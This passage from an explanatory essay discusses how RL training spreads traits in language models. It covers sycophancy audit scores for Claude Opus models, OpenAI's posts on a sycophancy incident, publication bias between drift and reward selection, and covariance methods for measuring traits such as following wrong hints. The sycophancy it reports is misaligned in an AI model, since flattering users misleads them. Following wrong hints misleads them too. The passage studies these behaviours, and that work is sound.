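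The same caution applies to comparisons between released models. Wu and colleagues describe Anthropic's automated audit for sycophancy, which ran about 4,000 investigations on each model. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. It is unknown how much of that difference would remain if Anthropic trained both models again.

Companies also decide which cases to publish and how much to reveal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first post on sycophancy as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more informative. OpenAI disclosed in the first post that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but only in the second that it had added a new reward and overruled some testers' doubts.

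Drift is especially unlikely to be identified as the cause in published cases, because when a trait spreads by pure drift, investigators have no consistent preference in the reward to find. Suppose models develop 100 odd habits, 50 through drift and 50 because of the reward. Investigators trace 30 of the reward-driven habits to their cause, and they also find a coincidental association with some reward for two of the habits that spread by drift. If companies publish only the cases they think they have solved, they will attribute all 32 habits to the reward and none to drift.

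The lack of published drift cases could equally mean that drift is rare. The theory of GRPO predicts little drift in broad habits, the ones users notice. An unexplained habit may also have a cause other than drift. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that language models overuse in scientific abstracts. Their comparisons of models suggested that training on human preferences had contributed to this overuse, but an exploratory study with human readers did not establish the mechanism.

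Measurements during training would be more informative than an investigation afterwards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Soubki and colleagues use Price's equation for a similar purpose. After each update, they calculate the covariance between a response's trait score and the factor by which its probability changed. Averaged over seeds, the sum of these covariances over a whole run came within 0.016 of the measured change in the tendency to follow wrong hints.

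However, this covariance includes the effects of luck, as it does in breeding. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as any trait that the reward does not target and whose average covariance is not zero, which would include a trait that had only drifted. A company could tell selection from drift by sampling new responses from a saved version of the model and scoring them. If the reward favours responses with the trait, the association should reappear in the new sample, whereas an accidental one should usually disappear.
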